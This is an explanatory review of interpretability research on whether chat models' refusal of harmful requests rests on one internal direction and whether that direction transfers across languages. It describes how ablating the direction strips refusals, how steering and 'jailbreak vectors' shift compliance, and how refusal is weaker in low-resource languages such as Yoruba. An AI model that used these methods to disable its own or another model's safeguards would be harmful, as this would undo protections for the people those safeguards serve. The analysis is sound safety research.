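# Limits of the single-direction account of refusal in multilingual models

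## What it means to say that refusal is a single direction

Refusal means that a chat model declines to answer a request, usually because the request is harmful. Developers train models to refuse after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This safety training focuses on English, and models refuse less reliably in many other languages. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that refusal in thirteen open chat models depended on one direction in each model's internal activations. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) then reported that the direction carries over between languages, based on tests in fourteen languages.

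The statement that refusal is a single direction is now used to make several different claims, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a language model stores information.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

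An activation, written *x* below, is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. The position matters because information flows forward through the text, so only vectors at or after the prompt's last token can reflect the whole prompt. Chat models wrap each request in template tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. Researchers usually look for refusal at these tokens, the last ones the model processes before it answers.

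Researchers look for directions rather than individual entries of the activation vector because no individual entry is special. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole activation space, and every weight matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A direction is a weighted combination of entries, and an activation's component along it is a single number that measures how strongly the activation points that way.

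### Extracting, removing and adding a direction

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations of each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts:

*r* = *μ* − *ν*

where *μ* is the harmful average and *ν* the harmless one. Take a residual stream with only two entries. Two harmful prompts give the activations (3, 7) and (5, 5), with average (4, 6); two harmless prompts give (0, 3) and (2, 1), with average (1, 2). The difference is *r* = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the vector of length one that points the same way is *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

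Directional ablation removes an activation's component along that direction:

*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*) *u*

For the harmful prompt at (5, 5), the component along *u* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7*u* = (4.2, 5.6) reduces that component to zero and leaves the part perpendicular to *u*, (0.8, −0.6), unchanged.

Activation addition pushes an activation along the direction instead:

*x*′ = *x* + *αr*

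The number *α* sets how far a prompt moves toward refusal, and a negative *α* moves it away. With *α* = 1, the harmless prompt at (2, 1) moves to (5, 5), the same point as one of the harmful prompts.

Theory supports the simple method of subtracting two averages. A post by the research group EleutherAI cites a theorem that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all the information a linear method could use to distinguish two classes of activations. In the toy example, ablation sends both pairs of prompts to the same two points, (−1.44, 1.08) and (0.8, −0.6). With real activations, ablation makes only the averages coincide.

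That theorem concerns the distinction drawn by the researcher's labels, harmful against harmless, and the direction may or may not be related to refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post in which Arditi and colleagues first announced their result, describes an earlier case in the chat model Vicuna 13B. Directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts still classified them accurately after adversarial suffixes had lowered the refusal rate, so they tracked harmfulness and did not predict refusal. Showing that a direction controls refusal requires intervening on it and observing what the model does.

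### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from three public collections of test prompts and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For each model, they computed a difference in means at each layer and kept the candidate that best suppressed refusal on a separate validation set. The models came from several open families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

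To test removal, they ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They checked each reply for stock refusal phrases and used a separate classifier to detect harmful content, since a reply can omit those phrases and still contain nothing harmful. To test addition, they added the direction only at the layer it came from while the model responded to 128 harmless instructions. Removing the direction prevented refusal of harmful instructions, and adding it caused models to refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for five books on machine learning by saying that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. In the April version of the work, the researchers had picked each direction based only on its effect when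 removed, so its success when added was a partly independent check.

The researchers' conclusion was narrower than the paper's title may suggest. They called the direction necessary for refusal based on the removal test and sufficient based on the addition test, and described the paper as more of an existence proof than a study of how best to extract such a direction. In the post, they made no claim about what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger, or nothing a person could interpret. They did not know how the model computes the direction from a prompt or turns it into the words of a refusal, and they were not certain that the finding would hold for later models.

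Ablating a single direction eliminated measured refusals in at least one later model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while performance on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). Because the starting rate was only 0.25, this is a weaker test than one on prompts that the model nearly always refuses.

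### Six claims

Applied to many languages, the single-direction account breaks up into six claims about a given model:

1. Removing one direction is enough to stop refusal in one language.
2. Adding that direction is enough to cause refusal in the same language.
3. The English direction works in other languages.
4. A direction from any language works in any other.
5. The directions from different languages are geometrically parallel.
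6. No other direction or mechanism controls refusal.

The 2024 experiments address claims 1 and 2 in English. Wang and colleagues distinguish claim 3, an "English-centric" hypothesis, from claim 4, a stronger "universality" hypothesis. They propose that parallel directions explain the transfer they observed.

Claim 4 requires more tests than claim 3. With fourteen languages, testing the English direction in every other language takes 13 pairs of source language (where the direction comes from) and target language (where its effect is tested). Testing every language's direction in every other language takes 182. Tests of the English direction also cannot establish claim 4, however many are run. Suppose that refusal in English depends only on a shared component, while refusal in some other language requires both the shared component and a local one. Removing the shared component stops refusal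 in both languages, so the English direction transfers. Removing the local component stops refusal only in the second language. An extraction procedure that picks the direction with the strongest effect in that language could well return the local component, which would have no effect in English.

This kind of asymmetry occurs in practice, though perhaps for a different reason. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extracted directions from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Ablating the English direction raised the compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse, to at least 97 per cent in all four languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6 per cent, against 5 per cent with no intervention, and ablating the Tajik direction raised it only to 33 per cent. Ivanova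 concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any target language. That is a little too strong, since ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25 to 72 per cent, but claim 4 plainly fails in this model while claim 3 holds. Without any intervention, the model already complies with 88 per cent of harmful prompts in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik, so there may have been too little refusal in those languages to extract a good direction from.

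Claim 5 concerns geometry, and its evidence is the cosine similarity between two directions, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. If two directions were exactly parallel, ablating one would be the same as ablating the other, so transfer would follow wherever either worked. Measured directions are only roughly parallel, however, and a moderate cosine can arise by chance where activations vary along few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson put the chance level (the 95th percentile for unrelated directions) at 0.41 for the template token where OLMo-3 settles on a reply.

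Directions can also have similar effects without being parallel. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for eleven categories of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals for lack of capability. The directions differ geometrically, but steering with any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

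### Why a working direction need not be the only one

Claims 1 to 5 could all be true while claim 6 is false. For example, a model might refuse whenever an activation's components along two perpendicular directions, *a* and *b*, add up to more than 5. Suppose harmful prompts have a component of 4 along each direction and harmless prompts have 0, so the difference in means is the diagonal (4, 4). Removing the diagonal from a harmful prompt lowers the total to 0 and stops refusal, while adding it to a harmless prompt raises the total to 8 and causes refusal. If every language works this way, the diagonal is the same in all of them and transfers perfectly. But removing *a* alone also stops refusal, because it leaves a total of 4, and adding 6 units along *a* alone also causes it. The same is true of *b*.

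Mechanisms in series are a harder case for the single-direction account than this model, which a defender could still describe as responding to one quantity, the sum, that *a* and *b* each partly control. Suppose early layers write a harmfulness direction, and later layers use it to compute a separate direction that triggers refusal. Removing either direction stops refusal and adding either one produces it, although they have different functions at different depths. In real models, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that each pass both the removal and the addition test.

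The effect of adding a vector to a model's activations is particularly weak evidence that no other vector would work as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. When a steering vector *r* is added with a small strength *α*, the model's output changes by approximately *αJr*, where *J* is the matrix that translates small changes in the activation into changes in the output. If a nonzero vector *w* satisfies *Jw* = 0, then adding any multiple of *w* to *r* leaves *αJr* unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same approximate effect. In two models and on five traits such as formality and politeness, they found that adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector made a negligible difference on average. They did not test refusal, and the differences would also be negligible if the original vectors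 had little effect.

The mathematical point is correct but shows less than it might seem to. The extra vector *w* has no effect of its own, so *r* + *w* is the same control as *r* and not a second mechanism. The extra vector also matters more in ablation than in addition. If *w* is perpendicular to *r* and equally long, and an activation has no component along *w*, then ablating *r* + *w* removes only half of the activation's component along *r*.

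If ablating the direction stops refusal, the model has no complete backup, meaning a second mechanism that the ablation leaves intact and that could produce refusal unaided on the same prompts. Partial backups are harder to rule out, because the intervention can disable them before the model answers. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers took 100 harmful prompts that the model always refused and pushed its activations away from refusal. The model complied with 94 per cent of the prompts when it could write new reasoning under the intervention, which looks like support for claim 1. Compliance was only 39 per cent when the original reasoning was held fixed, and 70 per cent with no reasoning. When reasoning written under the intervention was reused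 without it, compliance was 48 per cent. In this model at least, the written reasoning was therefore sustaining refusal alongside the direction, and a test that let the model rewrite it would have missed that.

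## The fourteen-language study that found a shared refusal direction

Most of the evidence that refusal works the same way across languages comes from experiments by Wang and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They machine-translated the English prompts of Arditi and colleagues into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba, and called the collection PolyRefuse. For each source language, they computed difference-in-means directions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most. They then removed or added that direction while a model responded to harmful prompts in other languages, and an automatic classifier judged the replies.

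In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe the English direction as nearly perfect at bypassing refusal in other languages, and report that directions from any safety-aligned language transfer just as well. The removal experiments largely support these claims, but the addition experiments and the geometric evidence provide weaker support.

### Refusal before any intervention

Removing a direction can reduce refusal only where a model already refuses, so Wang and colleagues measured how often three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, complied with harmful prompts without any intervention. They used 572 prompts per language. Llama complied with 1.9 per cent of the prompts in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba.

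Gemma refused most reliably, complying with less than 8 per cent of harmful prompts in every language except Yoruba, where it complied with 56.6 per cent. Qwen complied with 9.6 per cent even in English, and with more than 10 per cent in ten of the fourteen languages. No language has a baseline compliance rate between 30 and 56 per cent in any of the three models. This gap makes Yoruba easy to distinguish from the other languages, but it also means the study cannot show how transfer changes as refusal gradually weakens.

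### Removing directions from English and other languages

Wang and colleagues removed the English refusal direction from Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. In English, this repeats the 2024 test of claim 1, that removing one direction is enough to stop refusal. Compliance also rose substantially in all the other safety-aligned languages, regardless of script or language family, which supports claim 3, that the English direction works in other languages.

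Gemma refused less often in Yoruba to begin with, but its compliance still rose from 57 to 87 per cent. That is about 70 per cent of the largest possible rise, so most of Gemma's refusal in Yoruba depends on the direction found in English.

Testing claim 4, that a direction from any language works in any other, requires directions from languages other than English. The researchers chose German, Chinese and Thai because they differ in family and script and the models refuse fairly reliably in them. Removing the direction from any one of them raised compliance to around 90 per cent or more in every safety-aligned language, in all three models. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from about 58 per cent to over 90 per cent, slightly higher than with the English direction. This small difference gives no sign that English has a special status.

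Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also transferred to most other languages. Including English and Yoruba, there are eight source languages, which cover at most 104 of the 182 possible pairs of different source and target languages. The missing sources are Arabic, Dutch, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish. Their directions would probably transfer too, since all three models refuse more reliably in those six languages than in Thai, whose direction transferred well.

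Yoruba is the exception, because directions extracted from it transfer poorly to other languages, even though directions from other languages remove refusal in Yoruba. Claim 4 therefore does not hold for every one of the fourteen languages.

One possible explanation is that refusal works differently in Yoruba. Another is that, as with Bashkir and Tajik, the models refuse too seldom in Yoruba to yield a good direction. Removing the English direction also suppresses refusal in Yoruba, which rules out a wholly separate Yoruba mechanism, since that would have kept producing refusals. Yoruba could still have a local component that produces refusal only in combination with a shared one.

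In these experiments, a reply counts as compliant if the model did not refuse, even if the content is harmless. In one Korean example, Gemma accepted a request for demeaning material after the ablation but then wrote something supportive. Wang and colleagues report that such replies are a fairly small share of the total.

### Adding a direction

The addition experiments also used harmful prompts, so they succeed when compliance falls. Compliance fell almost to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, however, Gemma's compliance fell only from 58 to 28 per cent, and compliance stayed higher in Yoruba than in other languages whichever source language the direction came from.

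The near-zero results are limited evidence for claim 2, that adding the direction causes refusal, because compliance was already low in most languages. Gemma complies with 2.6 per cent of harmful prompts in Spanish without any intervention, so a fall to zero would change only about 15 of 572 replies. Compliance was by far the highest in Yoruba, where the intervention reduced it by about half. A stronger test would use harmless prompts in each language, as Arditi and colleagues did in English, because models normally answer those prompts and refusal therefore has room to rise.

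Later work found similar limits in other languages. When Ivanova added the English direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering with English activations restored refusal in four models in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. But transfer failed where the baseline was below 15 per cent, because of ceiling effects, and where it was above 60 per cent, because steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

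Removing the shared direction may transfer better than adding it because removal will reduce refusal in Yoruba as long as that refusal depends on the direction at all. Addition works only if later layers turn the added activation into a refusal when the prompt is in Yoruba, and a model that rarely refuses in Yoruba may not do this reliably. Addition would also transfer poorly if the added vector were too small for Yoruba.

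### Are the directions parallel?

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the refusal directions from different languages being parallel (claim 5). Their main evidence is a set of heatmaps showing, for each pair of languages, the cosine similarity between the source language's refusal direction and the target language's difference in means at every layer and each template token after the prompt.

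Similarity was highest near the layer the source direction came from: around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. Each model therefore seems to encode the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at similar depths and in similar directions across languages.

These cosines could reflect shared subject matter rather than refusal. The prompts are translations of one another, so any difference in topic between the harmful requests and the everyday instructions is much the same in every language. A model that represented topics independently of language would produce similar differences in means even if its refusal mechanisms varied across languages. The evidence connecting the shared direction to refusal comes from the ablation results.

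Wang and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the activations along the two axes on which they vary most. In the plot, arrows from the harmless average to the harmful one look roughly parallel across languages, which they take as confirmation of the transfer they observed. This is weak evidence, because the activations have thousands of dimensions and a two-dimensional plot can hide large differences in the rest. For example, the directions (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular, yet they look identical in a plot of their first two coordinates.

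Yoruba is also a problem for the geometric explanation. Wang and colleagues include it among the languages with approximately parallel directions, but its direction transfers poorly. It must therefore differ from the English direction in some way that affects transfer, perhaps because the selection procedure picked a different layer or token position. Ivanova found that in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the Yoruba direction diverged substantially from the English one at the layer used for extraction.

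### Why refusal is weaker outside English

Wang and colleagues propose that refusal is weaker in languages other than English, even with a shared direction, because the models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in those languages. In the PCA plots, the two groups form distinct clusters in English and less distinct ones in other languages. The harmful prompts that a model answered lie between the harmless prompts and the harmful prompts it refused.

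To measure the separation, the researchers used silhouette scores, a standard measure of how well data fall into clusters. For a single prompt, let *a* be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group, and *b* its average distance from the prompts in the other group. Its silhouette value is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the score for a language is the average over all its prompts. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. A negative value means that a prompt is closer, on average, to the other group than to its own.

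The toy example from the previous section had harmful prompts at (3, 7) and (5, 5) and harmless ones at (0, 3) and (2, 1). For the prompt at (3, 7), *a* is 2.83 and *b* is 5.54, which gives a silhouette value of 0.49. The average over all four prompts is 0.47, close to the score for English in Llama.

The table below compares the silhouette scores with compliance before any intervention, for six of the languages.

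| Language | Llama: compliance | Llama: silhouette | Qwen: compliance | Qwen: silhouette | Gemma: compliance | Gemma: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 9.6% | 0.389 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 13.5% | 0.241 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 21.0% | 0.214 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 14.9% | 0.196 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.253 | 23.4% | 0.223 | 7.9% | 0.287 |
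| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 74.0% | 0.288 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

English has the highest separation score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. Gemma's results for Yoruba also fit, with the lowest score and by far the weakest refusal. The results for Llama and Qwen do not fit. In Llama, Yoruba scores 0.317 and German 0.218, although the model complies with 83 per cent of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4 per cent in German. Across the five non-English languages in the table, Llama tends to comply more where the score is higher, the reverse of the prediction. In Qwen, as in Llama, Yoruba has the highest score after English.

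The result may also depend on the model's size. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Ivanova measured a silhouette score of 0.085 for Yoruba and 0.356 for English, which is consistent with this explanation.

Part of the problem may be that silhouette scores use distances in the whole activation space. Harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts could be far apart for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as topic, yet close together along the refusal direction. Measuring separation along that direction alone would be a better test.

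*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. It projects another language's difference in means onto the English direction and expresses the result as a percentage of the English direction's length. If the English direction is (3, 4) and another language's difference in means is (1.5, 2), their cosine similarity is 1, but the second language retains only 50 per cent of the English signal. A language's direction could therefore be parallel to the English one and still produce too weak a signal to trigger refusal, and neither cosines nor silhouette scores would reveal this.

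Wang and colleagues also tested a vector that depends less on the difference between harmful and harmless topics. In each of six languages (German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese), they subtracted the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused from the average on harmful prompts that it answered. They called the result a jailbreak vector. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

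Adding this vector to prompts the model had refused raised compliance from zero to between 20 and 38 per cent in Qwen and Gemma, and to between 21 and 100 per cent in Llama. Subtracting it from prompts the model had answered lowered compliance from 100 per cent to 25 per cent or less. Some of these averages are probably based on few examples, since Gemma complied with only about eight of the 572 German test prompts.

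The transfer experiments do not address claim 6, that no other direction or mechanism controls refusal, but the jailbreak vector is relevant to it. If the vector is the refusal direction reversed, the single-direction account predicts its effects. If it points in a different direction, it may be a second way to control refusal. The vector's effect on compliance is compatible with both possibilities.

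### What counts as a safety-aligned language

Wang and colleagues first described universality as covering every language within a model's abilities, but their conclusion limits it to safety-aligned languages, which they define as those with stable refusals that resist jailbreaks.

The researchers' definition of a safety-aligned language has no fixed cut-off. Their table of baseline compliance highlights rates above 10 per cent, but they treat German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned in Qwen, and Korean in Llama, even though all four exceed that rate. In practice, Yoruba is the only one of the fourteen languages they do not treat as safety-aligned.

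Some restriction of this kind is reasonable, because a method that finds directions by their effect on refusal needs a model that refuses. But it means the study shows only that refusal depends on a direction that works across languages where refusal is already fairly reliable. Refusal may take a different form in other languages the model can read.

Ivanova points out that Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language of the fourteen, and that its direction is the one that transfers poorly. This gives little support to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that transfer does not depend on how well resourced a language is. They also caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely limited data.

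### English and Chinese in a diffusion model

All the models in the fourteen-language study are autoregressive, so they write one token at a time and each token can depend only on earlier ones. A masked diffusion model instead starts with a reply of blanks and fills them in over repeated passes, and each position can depend on the whole text. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction transfers between languages in one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which was pretrained mainly on English, Chinese and code.

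The researchers extracted a difference-in-means direction in each language and removed it throughout generation while the model responded to 100 harmful test prompts. They counted replies that contained a stock refusal phrase and, separately, replies that a safety classifier judged safe. The listed phrases are in English, so the classifier is the better measure for Chinese.

Removing the English direction cut the share of safe replies to Chinese prompts from 99 to 31 per cent, and the share with refusal phrases from 97 to 1 per cent. Removing the Chinese direction cut the share of safe replies to English prompts from 100 to 9 per cent, and the share with refusal phrases from 86 to 3 per cent. The baselines listed for Chinese prompts are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for English prompts, so the two sets may have been swapped, but the falls are large either way.

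These results support claim 3 in a different architecture, and claim 4 for one language pair. The best English and Chinese directions also came from nearby layers, as in the autoregressive models. But both languages are well represented in LLaDA's training data, so the experiment does not test the kind of language in which Wang and colleagues found that transfer failed.

The architecture changed where the researchers could find a refusal direction. In an autoregressive model, tokens before the prompt carry no information about the prompt. In LLaDA, a direction taken from the template tokens before the prompt worked almost as well as one taken from the tokens after it. In English, removing the first direction left 19 per cent of replies safe, and removing the second left 16 per cent.

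Shnaidman and colleagues also applied LLaDA's English direction to the autoregressive model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no measurable change in refusal. They conclude that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture, but the test cannot show this. Residual stream entries have no fixed meaning, so two separately trained models can encode the same distinction along unrelated directions. A vector moved between two separately trained autoregressive models could fail for the same reason.

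## Extracting a refusal direction in each language

To compare refusal directions between languages, a researcher first has to extract one from each, and several choices along the way can make the directions look more alike or less alike than they are. Wang and colleagues adapted the English procedure of Arditi and colleagues as follows:

1. For each language, they listed the tokens with which the model typically begins a refusal.
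2. They scored each harmful prompt by how likely the model was to begin its reply with one of those tokens, and discarded the prompts with negative scores.
3. They sampled 128 of the remaining harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones.
4. They computed a difference in means at every layer and at each template token after the prompt.
5. They removed each of these candidate directions in turn and kept the one that lowered the refusal score most on a validation set of 32 prompts, as long as its removal did not disturb the model's other behaviour too much.

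Ivanova followed the same procedure for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, so any bias in it affects both studies.

### Scoring refusal by the first token

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the prompt, which gives 160 candidate directions per language. Generating and judging full replies for every candidate would be slow. The refusal score avoids this by using only the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. If *P* is the total probability of the listed refusal tokens, then

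refusal score = log *P* − log(1 − *P*)

The score is zero when *P* is 0.5, positive when *P* is higher and negative when *P* is lower. For example, a *P* of 0.9 gives a score of 2.2.

Wang and colleagues chose the tokens by running each model on harmful and harmless prompts in each language and taking the most frequent first tokens that were distinctive of replies to harmful prompts. The lists have one or two tokens per language. Most are first-person pronouns, such as "I" in English and "Ich" in German, because refusals often begin with words like "I cannot". In Korean, the token for Qwen and Gemma is instead the first syllable of an apology.

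Scores from different languages are therefore not quite on the same scale, because a listed pronoun can begin a helpful answer, while a listed apology rarely does. A short list can also miss real refusals. Suppose a model always refuses a prompt but begins with a listed token only 40 per cent of the time. The refusal score is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so step 2 would discard the prompt as one the model would answer. A language with more varied refusals would lose more prompts this way, and its direction would reflect only the refusals that begin with a listed token.

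For Qwen and Gemma, the Yoruba tokens are Yoruba pronouns ("Mo", "Mi" and "Emi"), but for Llama the token is "I", the same as in English. The most likely reason is that Llama, when it refuses a Yoruba request at all, often does so in English. If so, Llama's "Yoruba" direction comes from prompts that lead to an English refusal, which should make it resemble the English direction and transfer better. It still transfers poorly, so this choice of token cannot explain why Yoruba looks like an exception. However, "I" could also be the first piece of a Yoruba word. In that case, some of the prompts that passed the filter may not have led to refusals, which would make the direction worse.

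A score that depends on one token could also favour directions that control only the opening word. Removing a direction that only makes "Ich" more likely would lower the German refusal score without making the model more willing to help, and it would have no effect in Korean. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by judging full replies in the final tests. The German direction succeeded in those tests, whereas a direction for the word "Ich" would have failed even in German.

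### Discarding prompts that the model would answer

Step 2 is included because a model's activations on a prompt it is about to answer may contain little or no refusal. A negative score means that *P* is below one half, so the filter keeps only prompts on which the model will probably begin with a refusal token.

Keeping only the harmful prompts that the model refuses changes little in English, because Llama refuses about 98 per cent of them. In Yoruba it refuses about 17 per cent, so the filter discards most of the data and keeps an unusual subset on which the model behaves as it normally does in English.

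Filtering out the harmful prompts that a model answers can hide a large difference between languages. Suppose that, along the English refusal direction, harmful prompts that the model refuses lie 10 units from the harmless average, and those it answers lie 4 units away. (In the plots of Wang and colleagues, the answered prompts do lie between the harmless and the refused ones.) If the model refuses 17 per cent of harmful prompts in some language, the average over all of them is 0.17 × 10 + 0.83 × 4, or about 5 units, half the English figure. After filtering, the average is 10 units, the same as in English.

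Keeping only the harmful Yoruba prompts that the model refuses makes sense for testing whether it uses the same direction in Yoruba when it does refuse. But a direction extracted from those prompts does not describe how the model usually represents harmful Yoruba prompts, and it cannot explain why refusals are rare. Extracting the direction with and without this filter, and reporting both results, would separate the two questions.

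However, the filter also leaves few prompts in languages where the model seldom refuses. If 17 per cent of prompts pass, a researcher needs about 750 to end up with 128. In Tajik, where Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct refuses 8 per cent, the researcher needs 1,600. AdvBench, one of the three English collections behind PolyRefuse, has only 520 prompts, and researchers must set aside some of the data for testing. The directions for these languages therefore probably come from far fewer than 128 harmful prompts, which makes them noisier and less likely to transfer.

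Gemma refuses 43 per cent of harmful prompts in Yoruba, so about 300 prompts would be enough. Wang and colleagues report that Yoruba directions transfer relatively better in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, and attribute this to Gemma's stronger safety alignment in Yoruba. The larger number of usable prompts would explain it equally well. A simple control would be to extract the English direction again using only as many prompts as remain for Yoruba. If that direction also transfers poorly, the Yoruba result is weak evidence of anything specific to Yoruba.

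### Choosing a layer and a token position

Most differences in means do not control refusal, even when they come from the right layer. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three English directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing the selected direction lowered the refusal rate from 99 to 2 per cent. Removing a candidate from layer 12, near the selected direction's layer, left the refusal rate at 100 per cent. Removing one from layer 3 lowered it to 55 per cent, but also cut the model's score on a set of science questions from 52 to 33 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the last two "random" vectors, though they are differences in means that were candidates but were not selected.

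The procedure needs some protection against directions like the one from layer 3, which stop refusals by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *p* is the probability of a token before the ablation and *q* its probability afterwards, the divergence is

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where the sum runs over all possible first tokens. They rejected any candidate with a divergence above 0.2. For a sense of scale, if the likeliest first token falls from 90 to 62 per cent and all the others rise in proportion, the divergence is about 0.2.

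This limit may hide language-specific refusal mechanisms. Suppose refusal in Thai depended mainly on a direction that the model also uses to write Thai. Removing it would change the first token of ordinary Thai replies, so the procedure would reject it and return another direction that has a smaller effect in Thai and is perhaps more similar to the directions found in other languages. Refusal would then look more universal than it is. Reporting the best candidates that failed the limit, as well as the one that passed, would reveal such cases.

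The other part of the rule, choosing the candidate with the largest fall in refusal, can make refusal look less universal. With 160 candidates and 32 validation prompts, the choice may depend partly on luck, and another sample of prompts might have led to a different layer or token position. This risk is greatest where the refusal score has little room to fall, because the differences between candidates are then small compared with the noise. It does not inflate the compliance rates Wang and colleagues report, because they measured those on separate test prompts.

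### Harmfulness at the end of the instruction, refusal after it

The token position also affects what a direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token after it. They had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens are missing, even though the model has processed the whole request by the end of the instruction. This suggests that refusal sometimes forms only in the template tokens.

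Harmfulness and refusal always occur together when the only prompts are harmful ones that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, so researchers can't use these prompts alone to tell which of the two an activation reflects. Zhao and colleagues therefore added harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful prompts closer to refused harmful ones and refused harmless prompts closer to accepted harmless ones. At the last template token, activations instead grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

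The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts also made models refuse them, so researchers cannot tell which of the two directions they have found just by adding it and observing refusal.

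To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each instruction whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the instruction, and that the refusal direction triggers the words of a refusal without changing that judgement.

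The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless instruction and a typical refusal word. A direction that simply made "No" more likely would give the same result, however the model judged the instruction. The results for harmful instructions suggest that this happens. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", although it should not make a harmful instruction seem safe. In the comments on a longer post about the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may work in a fairly shallow way, by eliciting refusal tokens.

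In a multilingual comparison, a researcher may extract a harmfulness direction in each language and mistake it for a refusal direction. Recognising that a request is harmful requires little more than understanding it, so harmfulness directions could be nearly parallel across all the languages the model reads well. The mistake would then make refusal look universal even if its mechanism differed between languages.

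Wang and colleagues reduced this danger by taking candidates only from the template tokens after the instruction, and they describe their refusal directions as lying downstream of the point where the model identifies harmfulness. But the template tokens are not interchangeable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most effective directions came from the first of the five, a marker that ends the user's turn, and the last, a line break before the reply. Zhao and colleagues examined neighbouring positions and found the harmfulness pattern only at the last token of the instruction, so the marker after it probably does not give a pure harmfulness direction, though its direction may still differ from the one at the line break. If the procedure selects one position in English and another in Yoruba, a low cosine between the two directions could be due to the difference in position rather than language.

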